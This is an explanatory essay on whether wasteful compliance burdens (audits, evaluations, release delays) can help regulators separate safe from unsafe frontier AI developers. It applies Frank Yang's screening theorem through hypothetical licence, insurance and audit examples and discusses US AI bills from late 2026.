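# Can wasteful compliance burdens separate safe from unsafe AI developers?

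## The regulator's problem: developers know more about their safety than the state does

In economics, screening means offering people a choice so that what they pick reveals something they know and the other side does not. Insurers do this with deductibles. Drivers who expect few accidents will accept a large deductible in return for a lower premium, while drivers who expect many will pay more for full cover, so the insurer learns something about each driver's risk from the policy they choose. Economists developed the theory from the 1970s onwards, first for insurance and labour markets and later for the regulation of firms whose costs the regulator could not observe.

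Governments now have a problem of this kind with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts roughly five of them. A regulator would like to let the careful ones release their models and hold back the reckless ones, but it cannot tell from outside which are which. It could require months of audits, expensive tests and a long wait for approval, since perhaps only a developer that takes safety seriously would put up with them. These hardships would then separate careful developers from reckless ones even if they achieved nothing else. The economist Frank Yang has proved a theorem on when such hardships add nothing to a single useful requirement backed by fees. No published paper appears to apply the theorem to AI developers, so its application to them here is an inference,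 and the numerical examples are hypothetical.

### What a developer knows about itself

A developer can make a model safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests, limiting the tools it may use, or running a second system to monitor it. Any of these can make the product slower or less capable, and only the developer has the different versions needed to measure the loss. The loss may be small for a company that built its methods around safety early on, while another company might have to retrain its model from an early stage.

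The developer also knows how eager it is to deploy, which depends on factors like its cash reserves and how soon it expects a rival to launch. It knows more than any outsider about the harm its model may do, because it has seen the failures and near misses in its own tests. This knowledge is far from perfect, but for screening to matter, the developer only needs to know more than the state.

There is some evidence that developers know more about their safety than the state does. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders in September that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the most advanced models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. These groups were campaigning for binding rules, and they conceded in the same letter that voluntary agreements had brought some visibility. But people with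 other aims describe the same gap. Andrew Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom and favours a competitive market of independent verifiers over detailed rules, called the technology "hard to measure" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Rep. George Whitesides's office has promoted a bill that would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to track how AI systems research and develop their own successors, which suggests that the government does not already have a clear view of this work.

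Economists use the word *type* for what a developer privately knows about itself that affects its choices. A type can include several numbers, and they may favor different choices. For example, a developer with low safety costs may still be in a great hurry. A type excludes anything the regulator can look up, such as the company's size. A law can set heavier duties for larger companies without having to induce them to reveal how large they are.

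### One licence, two developers

Take two developers, one careful and one reckless, and a regulator that cannot tell them apart. The regulator can check whether a developer meets a safety standard. What it cannot see is how much capability, and so how much money, the developer gives up to meet it. Permission to deploy is worth the same to both, and the only difference between them is that the careful one finds safety cheaper. In millions of dollars:

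| | Careful developer | Reckless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of permission to deploy | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of meeting a basic standard | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of meeting a strict standard | 30 | 70 |
| Extra cost of strict over basic | 20 | 50 |

Suppose that moving from the basic standard to the strict one prevents 40 of expected harm, whichever developer makes the move. The move costs the careful developer 20 and the reckless one 50, so it is worth making only for the careful developer. Asking less of the reckless developer may seem perverse. If a catastrophe were possible, 40 would be far too low, and the regulator might refuse to grant anyone a basic licence. The example uses a small figure so that the regulator has a reason to deal with both developers.

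The safety standard is the *productive requirement*, which the regulator values for its own sake. A *fee* is a payment from the developer to the regulator, or the reverse if it is negative. Suppose also that the regulator values revenue, since each dollar it collects replaces a dollar of tax. If it could tell which developer was careful and which was reckless, it would give the careful one a strict licence for a fee of 70 and the reckless one a basic licence for a fee of 80, leaving neither with any surplus.

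The regulator cannot see a developer's type, so it has to publish a *menu*, a list of options that each pair a standard with a fee, from which any developer may choose. If the menu contains those same two licences, the scheme fails. The careful developer gets nothing from the strict licence (100 less 30 less 70) but 10 from the basic licence (100 less 10 less 80), so it will pose as reckless.

To prevent this, the regulator must satisfy two kinds of condition. A *participation constraint* requires that a developer do at least as well by taking its licence as by declining every licence. The payoff from declining is called its outside option, which is zero in this example. An *incentive constraint* requires that a developer do at least as well with the licence meant for it as with the licence meant for the other type. If the regulator lowers the fee on the strict licence from 70 to 60, both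 conditions hold for both developers. The careful developer then gets 10 from either licence, and a fee slightly below 60 would make it prefer the strict one. The reckless developer breaks even on the basic licence and would lose 30 on the strict one.

The 10 that the careful developer keeps is its *information rent*, the gain it makes because the regulator cannot observe its type. The fee for the basic licence leaves no gain for a company for which meeting the basic standard costs 20. The careful developer can meet the same standard for 10, so it would gain 10 by taking the basic licence. As long as that licence is on offer, the regulator must leave the careful developer at least that much.

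The regulator could also withdraw the basic licence, which would let it charge 70 for the strict one and eliminate the rent. The reckless developer would stay out, because a strict licence is worth only 30 to it before any fee. The state would lose the 80 that developer would have paid, along with whatever good its model would have done.

This works because the step from basic to strict costs the careful developer 20 and the reckless one 50. With any discount between those two figures, the careful developer takes the step and the reckless one does not. Had the step cost both of them 35, any discount large enough to move one would have been large enough to move the other, and no pair of fees could have separated them for certain. The general condition is that, of any two types, the same one finds every further step of the requirement cheaper. Economists call this *single crossing* because,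 if you draw curves of the standards and fees that leave each type equally well off, a curve for one type crosses a curve for the other at most once. Where the condition holds, the regulator can sort many types with a single instrument, a discount for each step up in the standard. Each developer keeps moving up until the next step would cost more than the discount for it.

### Three burdens and the reasons for imposing them

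A licence can require more than meeting a standard and paying a fee. Three other requirements come up repeatedly in AI policy: audits, compute-heavy evaluations and delayed release. In an audit, outside inspectors go through a developer's records and question its staff, which takes time away from work on models and exposes secrets. Compute-heavy evaluations put the model through very large numbers of test tasks, using processing power ("compute") that could otherwise train its successor or serve customers. Delayed release leaves a finished model idle while rivals sell theirs. The United States already has a mild version of delayed release. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review.

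A regulator may impose any of these requirements to make AI safer or to learn something. An audit may uncover lax security. An evaluation may show that a model can break into computer networks, and a delay may give the owners of those networks time to repair them. Whether the requirement is justified is then an ordinary cost-benefit question.

A regulator may also impose a requirement as a deterrent, hoping that its unpleasantness will drive away the wrong applicants. If the regulator would still insist on an audit whose report nobody read and which changed nothing at the company, it wants the audit for the hardship it imposes.

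Here, *burden* means a required action that uses up a developer's resources, creates no net social value, and serves only to sort safe developers from unsafe ones. Few real requirements are entirely burdens, but many have parts that could be. If a 500-page questionnaire gives the regulator no more information than a 50-page one would, the other 450 pages are a burden. If reviewers need only one month of a six-month wait, the last five months are a burden too. The dispute is about this excess, so an argument for audits or testing in general does not settle it.

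Compliance burdens can also become excessive without anyone intending it. The Institute for Security and Technology, analyzing a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, pointed out that a pre-release gate would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier model. An agency that falls behind may keep demanding evaluations whose results it cannot use. Developers still have to pay for these evaluations, which then serve only as a deterrent.

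### The proposals of late 2026

Three bills in the US Congress would write requirements of this sort into law. None had passed by 4 December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what they require of developers beforehand.

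Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the licence in the example. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the checking. Schiff announced the bill on 3 December in a news release that Targeted News Service carried.

The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, which Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a day earlier. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, even internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An earlier announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also mentions civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that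 poses a serious and immediate danger. That power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues regard this delay as the draft's biggest problem.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It grew out of a June 2026 draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists independent verification organisations among the terms that draft would define. The version Rep. Jay Obernolte sponsored in July would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's later revision still relies on outside verifiers and sets no binding federal safety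 standards.

Without waiting for any of them, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues also report.

Approval, audits and evaluations take place before any harm, when the regulator knows least. Liability charges a developer after the harm, so a company that expects its model to misbehave expects to pay more, and the regulator does not have to identify that company in advance.

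The sponsors defend their measures as sources of information. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies who would evaluate and report risks. Maloy spoke of bringing in outsiders to check the companies' work. Neither argues for using burdensome compliance to screen out unsafe developers, and some of their colleagues see compliance costs purely as a loss. A statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, for example, praised the July bill for sparing smaller innovators needless red tape. Once such a regime exists, though, someone has to decide how many evaluations to demand and how long a review may last. Anyone who wants more evaluations or longer reviews will then be able to argue that a tougher process also deters unsafe developers.

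A developer's willingness to make sacrifices for safety looks like better evidence of good intentions than its statements do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built part of its reputation on this willingness. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the company has always presented itself as ready to make sacrifices for safety, even against its own interests, but argued that a weak bill it had circulated in Washington made this claim unconvincing. A legal hurdle would put every developer to the same kind of test before release.

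Every developer pays the same million dollars when the fee is a million dollars, but a long audit or a month's delay may burden one company far more than another. If it burdens the reckless developer more, it gives the regulator a way to tell reckless from safe that a fee alone does not. This suggests that sufficiently burdensome requirements would keep unsafe developers away while safe ones put up with them. But the requirements have to improve on what the regulator could do without them. In the licence example, a strict standard and a fee of 70, paid to the Treasury, were enough to keep the reckless developer out.

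## When burdens add nothing: the theorem and the positive-correlation condition

In his Nobel lecture, *Information and the Change in the Paradigm in Economics*, Stiglitz (2001) imagined an insurer that wants healthy customers and opens its office on the fifth floor of a building without a lift. Only people with a strong heart would climb up to apply. The insurer would have to choose the floor and the premium together, since people will climb further for a cheaper policy. Stiglitz also noted that once people know what the stairs are for, someone in poor health may struggle up them to fool the insurer.

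The climb produces nothing of value, so it is a burden, like an audit whose report nobody reads. *Costly Multidimensional Screening* (Yang, 2025) uses two small examples to show that whether the climb raises the insurer's profit depends on who finds it hard.

### Stairs and queues

An insurer faces two kinds of buyer in equal numbers and cannot tell them apart. The high-risk buyer values insurance more but also makes more claims. In one example the burden is a climb and in the other it is a wait in a queue:

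| | Low-risk buyer | High-risk buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of full cover | 2 | 3 |
| Insurer's cost of providing it | 0 | 2.5 |
| Cost of climbing the stairs | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of queueing | 1 | 0 |

The insurer can also sell partial cover. Half cover is worth half as much to the buyer and costs the insurer half as much.

Without any burden, the insurer does best by selling full cover to everyone at a price of 2. It collects 2 from each buyer and pays out 2.5 on the high-risk half, so its average profit is 3/4. At a price of 3, only high-risk buyers would stay, and the profit averaged over all potential buyers would fall to 1/4. The insurer loses 0.5 on each high-risk buyer at a price of 2, but raising the price would drive out the low-risk buyers first.

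Now the insurer moves upstairs and keeps the price at 2. The low-risk buyer climbs without effort and buys. For the high-risk buyer, the climb cancels out the gain of 1 from the policy, so this buyer stays away. The insurer earns 2 on half of the applicants and nothing on the rest, which raises the average profit from 3/4 to 1. At these numbers both buyers are indifferent, and the calculation assumes that the low-risk buyer buys and the high-risk buyer does not. A slightly longer climb and a slightly lower price would give both a definite reason to make these choices, while barely reducing profit.

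With the same numbers, the insurer could do even better by keeping the upstairs policy at 2 and also selling full cover on the ground floor at 3. High-risk buyers would pay 3 to avoid the stairs, and the average profit would reach 5/4, the entire gain from insuring both kinds of buyer.

Queueing works differently because high-risk buyers don't mind it. Yang suggests they may be more likely to be out of work and so have time to spare. A queue for the full policy would drive away the buyers the insurer wants, but the insurer could try using a queue to move high-risk buyers to a smaller policy. Suppose it sells full cover at 2 with no wait, and half cover at 1/2 to anyone who waits for half the usual time. The low-risk buyer gains nothing by switching, since half cover is worth 1, its price is 1/2, and the wait is a burden equivalent to another 1/2. The high-risk buyer gets a surplus of 1 from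 either policy, and Yang supposes that this buyer takes the smaller one. Small changes to the price and the wait would again break the ties.

This menu sorts the buyers by giving the high-risk buyer less cover than the low-risk buyer. Prices alone cannot do this, because under them the buyer who gains more from each extra unit of cover always ends up with at least as much cover as the other. But the menu's average profit is only 5/8, compared with 3/4 for the plain policy. The insurer has to cut the price by 1.5 to move a high-risk buyer to half cover, and it saves only 1.25 in claims. This change would raise profit only if full cover for this buyer cost the insurer more than the 3 it is worth to the buyer, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

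So a menu can make people reveal their type and still be a bad one. A regulator who finds that careful and reckless developers respond differently to an audit does not yet know whether the audit is worth imposing.

### The model

In Yang's model, a principal writes a menu and an agent chooses from it. For AI, the principal is the regulator and the agent is a developer. Each option combines a productive allocation *x*, a burden *y* and a fee *t*. The allocation is a single number, such as the amount of insurance cover or the level of a licence. The burden can be one hardship or several, such as ten days of audit and a thousand hours of testing.

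The agent's type also has separate parts for the two components. The number θA describes how much the agent gains from the productive allocation, and a developer with a higher θA is a higher type. The list of numbers θB describes how easily the agent bears the various burdens, with higher numbers meaning that it bears them more easily. The regulator does not see either, but it knows how common each combination is. The payoffs are

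developer: uA(x, θA) + uB(y, θB) − t

regulator: vA(x, θA) + vB(y, θB) + t

The functions uA and vA give what the developer and the regulator get from the productive allocation, and uB and vB give what they get from the burden. If the developer declines every option, both get zero.

Because the terms are added together, an audit costs a given developer the same whether it comes with a basic licence or a strict one. This assumption is restrictive, and a delay that reduces the value of the licence itself does not fit it directly.

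*y* counts as a burden because uB + vB is at most zero for every *y* and every type. The regulator may gain from an audit, but never more than the developer loses. An audit is still a burden if the developer loses 5 and the regulator gains 3. The menu can always include options with no burden, under which neither side gains or loses.

Yang assumes two things about the productive component. The first, *increasing differences*, is that a higher type gains strictly more from any increase in *x* than a lower type does. This is the single-crossing condition from the licence example. The second is that a higher type gets at least as much as a lower type from any given *x*.

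The *surplus condition* concerns the combined payoff of the developer and the regulator, sA = uA + vA. It requires that if raising *x* from one level to another increases this total for some type, it also does so for every higher type. In the insurance examples, full cover creates a surplus of 2 with the low-risk buyer and 0.5 with the high-risk buyer. Both are positive, so the condition holds. It holds automatically if the regulator's payoff from *x* does not depend on the developer's type, but it can fail if the developer that gains most from deploying also does the most harm.

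### Positive correlation

The last condition is that preferences are *positively correlated*, meaning that developers with a higher θA tend to have a higher θB. Developers who gain more from the productive allocation then also tend to find burdens easier to bear.

For a single burden, such as an audit, "tend to" means that for any given cost, the share of high types who could get through for less is at least as large as the share of low types who could. Statisticians call this *first-order stochastic dominance*. It allows exceptions. If 60% of high types and 40% of low types could get through an audit for less than $5 million, the remaining 40% of high types would still find it harder than those 40% of low types would.

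With several burdens, θB is a list, and the whole list has to shift upwards as θA rises. This means that the average of f(θB) among developers with a given θA must not fall as θA rises, for any bounded function f that never decreases when an entry in the list goes up. Yang (2022) noted in an earlier version of *Costly Multidimensional Screening* that the burdens need not be positively correlated with each other. Developers that find audits easy may find testing hard, as long as the list as a whole shifts upwards with θA.

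However, checking the burdens one at a time is not enough, because a combination can be harder for high types even when neither burden is harder for them on its own. For example, half of the low types might find both audits and testing easy, while the other half find both hard. Every high type might find exactly one of the two easy, with half finding audits easy and half finding testing easy. Each burden is then easy for half of each group, so neither one alone shows a negative correlation. But if a regulator demands both, half of the low types get through easily and none of the high types do.

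The condition therefore has to cover every hardship the regulator could impose, separately and in combination. A single hardship that high types find harder may be enough to make burdens useful again. A regulator has many hardships to choose from, so evidence about one kind of audit would not show that the condition holds for all of them.

### The theorem

By Theorem 1 in Yang, if the surplus condition holds and preferences are positively correlated, some menu without burdens does at least as well for the principal as any other menu. This menu sorts agents only by the productive allocation and the fee, and does not depend on θB. Burdens add nothing under these conditions because they can only stop low types from posing as high types, which well-designed fees already do.

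The theorem also has a uniqueness part. If every burden is *strictly costly*, meaning that it destroys some surplus whoever bears it, then every optimal menu leaves burdens out, except perhaps for a set of types with zero probability. The queueing example shows why the extra assumption is needed. High-risk buyers don't mind queueing, so the insurer could make them wait for their full policy and still earn 3/4. If they minded even slightly, the insurer would have to lower the price to compensate them and would earn less than it does without the queue.

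The result covers any number of types and does not depend on a specific formula for the cost of a burden. It also allows the principal's payoff to depend on the agent's type, as the insurer's does and as a regulator's would if some developers caused more harm than others.

In the licence example, the careful developer is the high type because safety costs it less. The best menu charged 60 for the strict licence and 80 for the basic one, which brought in 140. Suppose we add an audit that produces no information and costs the careful developer 5 and the reckless one 15. This satisfies the positive-correlation condition, and an advocate of tough compliance would hope for it, since the audit costs the reckless developer three times as much.

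The regulator cannot gain from the audit. If it attaches the audit to the strict licence, it has to lower that fee from 60 to 55, or the careful developer will switch to the basic licence. The audit isn't needed to keep the reckless developer away from the strict licence, because that developer would lose 30 by taking it even without the audit. Attaching the audit to the basic licence is worse. The reckless developer would then pay only 65 for that licence. At that fee, the careful developer could take the basic licence, bear an audit burden of 5 and be left with 20, so the regulator would have to cut the strict fee to 50, and revenue would fall from 140 to 115.

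If the costs are reversed, so that the audit costs the careful developer 15 and the reckless one 5, the regulator can attach the audit to the basic licence and charge 75 for that licence. The careful developer would then gain nothing by taking it (100 less 10 for the standard, 15 for the audit and 75 for the fee), so the regulator can raise the strict fee to 70. Revenue rises from 140 to 145. In this example, an audit is useful only if it costs the careful developer more than the reckless one. It discourages the careful developer from settling for a low standard but does not keep the reckless developer out.

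Both results depend on the careful developer being the high type, the one with more to gain from a licence. If the reckless developer had more to gain, an audit that was harder for it would mean negative correlation, as the stairs did for the high-risk buyer.

Yang argues that if a seller who understands its market makes customers queue or collect coupons, we should expect the customers who value the product most to find these tasks more burdensome than others do. Likewise, anyone who defends a wasteful regulatory hurdle as a way to sort developers is implicitly claiming that the hurdle is harder for those with the most to gain, or that one of the theorem's other assumptions fails.

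### What negative correlation does and does not establish

Yang proves what he calls a partial converse. Proposition 1 takes as given a distribution of types with a density, at least two possible productive allocations and at least one burden. If the ability to bear some burden tends to fall as θA rises, in the same sense of stochastic dominance, and is not independent of θA, then *there exist* payoff functions, satisfying the surplus condition, for which some menu with a burden beats every menu without one. Burdens may still be useless for other payoff functions with the same distribution of types, so the result does not show that burdens help whenever high types find them harder.

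The proof builds a case in which burdens work. In a version with round numbers, the regulator cares only about revenue. Half of developers value a licence at 100 and half at 200. An audit costs almost nothing to half of them and 200 to the other half. Without the audit, the regulator can charge 100 and sell to everyone or charge 200 and sell to half, and either way it collects 100 per developer on average. Now suppose it sells the licence for 200 without an audit or 100 with one. Developers that find the audit easy take it and pay 100. Of the others, those that value the licence at 200 pay the full price, and the rest leave.

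If there is no correlation, a quarter of all developers value the licence highly and find the audit hard. The average revenue is then again 100, with 50 from those who take the audit and 50 from those who pay to avoid it. Revenue rises to 110 if negative correlation raises that share to 30%, and falls to 90 if positive correlation lowers it to 20%. Even a slight negative correlation raises revenue above 100, but only because the audit is free for some developers and ruinous for others. Yang can choose payoffs that extreme because he only has to show that suitable ones exist.

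Milder and perhaps more realistic costs can give the opposite answer. Suppose again that half of all developers value a licence at 100 and half at 200, but that the audit costs the first group 10 and the second group, the high types, 15. High types find the audit harder, so the correlation is negative. If the regulator sells the licence with the audit for 90, high types can get 95 by taking it (200 less 15 less 90), so the regulator can charge them at most 105 for a licence without the audit. Its average revenue is then 97.5, which is less than the 100 it would get by charging everyone 100 with no audit.

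### Comparing the burden with the prize

The audit fails in this last case because it takes 10% of the licence's value from low types and only 7.5% from high types. If it cost the high types 30, or 15% of the value, the regulator could charge them 120 to avoid it, and average revenue would rise to 105. The regulator breaks even when the audit costs high types 20, so that both groups lose 10%.

Yang has a variant of the theorem that uses this comparison. It applies when payoffs are *multiplicative*, so that the developer gets

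θA · u(x) + θB · c(y) − t

where θA is positive, the entries of θB are zero or negative, and c(y) measures how much of each burden the developer has to bear. The condition now concerns the ratio θB/θA, the cost of a burden relative to the value of the productive allocation. If this ratio tends to rise towards zero as θA rises, again in the sense of stochastic dominance, then some optimal menu uses no burdens. Yang points out that this is easier to satisfy than the original condition when burdens are never pleasant. High types may lose more from an audit in dollars, provided that they tend to lose a smaller share of what the licence is worth to them.

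This could matter a good deal for large AI companies. A company with more to gain from deployment may well face a higher dollar cost from a long audit, because its staff and computers could be put to more valuable uses. The ordinary condition would then fail, but the ratio condition might still hold.

The variant, however, assumes that the principal's cost of granting *x* does not depend on the agent's type and that the burden neither benefits nor harms the principal. The insurer in the examples violates the first assumption because high-risk buyers cost it more. A regulator would also violate it if one developer's model were likely to do more harm than another's at the same safety standard. The variant therefore suits a regulator that wants to learn which developers have low safety costs, but one that wants to learn which developers are dangerous has to rely on the main theorem and its stricter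 form of positive correlation.

Comparing shares also helps in a setting closer to public policy. In *Screening Frontiers*, Yang (2026) asks when a government that already taxes income should also impose ordeals, the usual term in public economics for burdens on people who claim a benefit. The principal in the earlier theorem counts every dollar of revenue and gives no weight to the agent's own gain, which may seem too harsh for a government. The government in Yang's model cares about people's welfare and values a dollar for a less able worker at least as much as a dollar for a more able one. Taxes alone are still optimal if the ordeal is no more burdensome for more able workers than for less able ones.

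An ordeal can still fail even if more able workers find it harder. The paper considers workers deciding whether to take a job at a given income, and compares how strongly they respond to the same small percentage cut in tax with and without the ordeal. Under some further conditions on payoffs, an ordeal that weakens this response is useless. The response weakens, for instance, when the ordeal takes a smaller share of the net gain from work for more able workers than for less able ones. When it takes a larger share for more able workers, Yang finds that ordeals can be useful, and that a case with only two types of worker is enough to show this.

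## Why the theorem holds

An audit can burden one developer more than another, while a fee is the same for every developer, so it isn't obvious that a regulator with fees can always do without audits. Burdens also make many more menus possible, such as the queueing menu, in which the high-risk buyer got less cover than the low-risk one. A proof that burdens add nothing has to account for all of these menus.

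Yang shows how to turn any menu with burdens into a menu without them that is at least as good for the regulator. The argument is easiest to follow when developers differ in only one way. Suppose that a single number θ determines both how much a developer gains from a licence and how easily it bears an audit, and that the two rise together.

### Turning the burden into a fee

The regulator goes through the menu and removes the burden from each option. In exchange, it raises the fee by whatever that burden cost the type the option was meant for. Yang calls the result a *reconstruction* of the menu. If x(θ), y(θ) and t(θ) are the allocation, burden and fee meant for type θ, the new fee is

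t̃(θ) = t(θ) − uB(y(θ), θ)

An unpleasant burden makes uB negative, so subtracting uB raises the fee. A developer that used to pay 65 and undergo an audit costing it 15 now pays 80 with no audit.

As long as each developer still takes the option meant for it, no developer is better or worse off than before. The regulator gains −(uB + vB), which is never negative because a burden creates no net value. If an audit cost the developer 5 and was worth 3 to the regulator, the regulator gives up 3 and collects 5, for a net gain of 2. When burdens are strictly costly, the regulator gains a strictly positive amount from each developer that had a burden, so Yang can also show that optimal menus leave such burdens out.

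The difficulty is that developers may now want different options. The audit cost each of them a different amount, but the fee that replaces it is the same for anyone who takes the option. Consider a high type θ that is thinking of posing as a lower type θ̂:

| Payoff of the high type | Reason |
|---|---|
| uA(x(θ), θ) − t̃(θ) | This is what it gets from its own option after the change. |
| = uA(x(θ), θ) + uB(y(θ), θ) − t(θ) | The new fee leaves it exactly as well off as before. |
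| ≥ uA(x(θ̂), θ) + uB(y(θ̂), θ) − t(θ̂) | In the original menu, it did not prefer the lower type's option. |
| ≥ uA(x(θ̂), θ) + uB(y(θ̂), θ̂) − t(θ̂) | The lower type finds the burden at least as hard as the high type does. |
| = uA(x(θ̂), θ) − t̃(θ̂) | This is what it would get from the lower type's option after the change. |

The lower type's fee has risen by the amount that type would have paid to avoid the burden. A high type finds the burden easier, so it would have preferred the burden to the fee increase. It therefore still has no reason to pose as the lower type, and all the downward constraints hold.

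By contrast, the change makes it more attractive for a low type to pose as a higher one. The higher type's fee rises only by the small amount the burden cost that type, while the low type avoids a burden that would have cost it more. The upward constraints may therefore fail, as they do in the queueing menu. There, the high-risk buyer was to take half cover for 1/2 after a wait. Waiting costs this buyer nothing, so the reconstruction removes the wait and leaves the price at 1/2. The high-risk buyer still gets 1 from either policy. But half cover is worth 1 to the low-risk buyer, who gets nothing from full cover at 2 and would now gain 1/2 by switching.

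In the licence example, the regulator charged 65 for a basic licence with an audit and 50 for a strict licence without one. The audit cost the careful developer 5 and the reckless one 15. Replacing the audit with a fee of 15 raises the price of the basic licence to 80 and total revenue from 115 to 130. The careful developer could previously get 20 from either licence, but the basic one now gives it only 10, so the regulator can raise the strict fee from 50 to 60. This brings revenue to 140, the same as in the best menu without audits.

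If the audit instead cost the careful developer 15 and the reckless one 5, the regulator would charge 75 for the basic licence with the audit and 70 for the strict one. The reconstruction gives fees of 80 and 70, which the regulator would charge if it could tell the developers apart. Revenue would be 150 if the careful developer bought the strict licence, but at a fee of 70 it would gain nothing from doing so. It would take the basic licence instead and gain 10. The downward constraint fails because the audit costs the higher type more, which positive correlation rules out.

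The exchange also requires that the regulator can charge whatever fee replaces the burden, and that a dollar is worth as much to the regulator as it costs the developer. The audit's cost must also be separate from the licence's value. Otherwise, removing the audit would change the licence's value by a different amount for each developer that might take it.

The variant of the theorem for multiplicative payoffs, which concerns the share of a licence's value that a burden takes, needs a different reconstruction. The regulator replaces the audit with a smaller productive allocation at the same fee. Suppose again that half of developers value a licence at 100 and lose 10 in an audit, while the other half value it at 200 and lose 15. The regulator sells the licence for 90 with an audit and 105 without. It could replace the audited licence with an unaudited one that also costs 90 but covers only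 nine-tenths of the model's uses. Low types lose 10 either way. High types would lose 20 with the restricted licence rather than 15 with the audited one, so the regulator can raise the price of the full licence to 110 without making them switch. Average revenue rises from 97.5 to 100.

If the audit cost high types 30, the same exchange would make the cheaper licence more attractive to them, and the downward constraint would fail. The comparison therefore depends on costs as shares of the licence's value, not on dollar amounts. The exchange is safe only if granting a smaller allocation doesn't make the regulator worse off, which is one reason the variant restricts the regulator's payoffs more than the main theorem does.

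### Why the regulator can ignore upward constraints

The reconstruction gives the regulator a menu that has no burdens and satisfies every downward constraint, but low types may want to pose as higher ones. Yang's *downward sufficiency theorem* solves this problem for menus that consist only of a productive allocation and a fee. If the surplus condition holds and the regulator looks for the best such menu while ignoring every upward constraint, at least one of the best menus will satisfy those constraints anyway.

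With two types, a regulator that ignores upward constraints doesn't have to prevent the low type from posing as the high type. It therefore gives the high type the allocation that creates the most surplus and collects as much of that surplus as it can through the fee.

The best menu never gives the low type a larger allocation than the high type. If a menu did, the larger allocation would create no more surplus with the high type than the high type's own allocation does. By the surplus condition, it would create no more with the low type either. The regulator could therefore reduce the low type's allocation to the high type's level without losing any surplus. The high type would then gain less by posing as the low type, so the regulator could charge it more.

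The regulator sets the difference between the two fees so that the high type is just willing to choose its own option. In the licence example, this makes the discount for the strict licence 20, less than the 50 that the reckless developer would need to choose it. Single crossing ensures that a fee difference that is just enough for the high type is never enough to make the low type choose the high type's option.

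The same reasoning applies to the queueing menu. Once the insurer has removed the wait, it can move the high-risk buyer from half cover at a price of 1/2 to full cover at a price of 2, which raises revenue by more than it raises claims. The low-risk buyer then has no cheap half-cover policy to switch to, so the upward constraint holds again.

If full cover for the high-risk buyer cost the insurer 4 instead of 2.5, this repair would lose money. Yang worked through that case in the 2022 version of the paper. The most profitable menu that ignores the upward constraint would sell full cover to the low-risk buyer at 2 and pay the high-risk buyer 1 to go without insurance, for an average profit of 1/2. But low-risk buyers would ask for the payment too, and without burdens the insurer could at best break even. A queue for the payment would solve the problem, because waiting would cancel the payment's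 value for low-risk buyers and would not bother high-risk buyers. The surplus condition rules out this case, in which full cover creates surplus with the low-risk buyer and destroys it with the high-risk one.

### Many types and the dip in the menu

With more than two types, the regulator has to account for developers posing as any type below their own. Economists usually compare each type only with the next one down. If the resulting allocations fall at some point as the type rises, they smooth out the dip, because a menu that satisfied all the constraints could not contain one. Yang can't rule out dips this way, because when the regulator ignores upward constraints, suitable fees can support any pattern of allocations, including one with a dip. He has to show instead that the regulator would not want a dip.

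Adding a third developer to the licence example shows why. Permission to deploy is still worth 100 to each developer, and moving from the basic standard to the strict one still prevents 40 of harm. The middling developer's costs lie between those of the other two:

| | Careful | Middling | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of meeting the basic standard | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Cost of meeting the strict standard | 30 | 60 | 70 |
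| Extra cost of strict over basic | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Menu with a dip | Strict, fee 30 | Basic, fee 75 | Strict, fee 30 |
| Menu without a dip | Strict, fee 60 | Basic, fee 80 | Basic, fee 80 |

The menu with a dip holds the reckless developer to a higher standard than the middling one. The menu's fees are the highest that the downward constraints allow. The reckless developer breaks even at a fee of 30. The middling developer could get 10 from the reckless developer's licence, so the fee for its own licence must leave it 10 as well. The careful developer could get 40 from the reckless developer's licence but only 15 from the middling developer's, so its fee must leave it 40.

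Yang proves that this pattern holds in general. When the regulator sets the best fees for a given set of allocations, each type above the lowest is indifferent between its own option and the largest allocation that any lower type receives. No higher type is tempted by an option inside a dip. In the example, the regulator can choose the middling developer's standard without affecting what the careful developer pays.

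The regulator should therefore choose that standard on surplus alone. The strict standard would cost the middling developer 45 more and prevent 40 of harm, so basic is the right choice. The surplus condition then implies that the strict standard isn't worth imposing on the reckless developer either, and it would cost that developer 50 more. Moving the reckless developer down to basic raises surplus by 10. It also lowers information rents from 40 to 10 for the careful developer and from 10 to 5 for the middling one. The regulator's total, counting fees and prevented harm, rises from 215 to 260.

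If the strict standard had been worth imposing on the middling developer, the regulator could have gained by moving that developer up to it instead. Either way, the menu with a dip was not the best available. It also violated an upward constraint, because the reckless developer would have gained 5 by taking the middling developer's basic licence. In the menu without a dip, no developer wants to pose as another.

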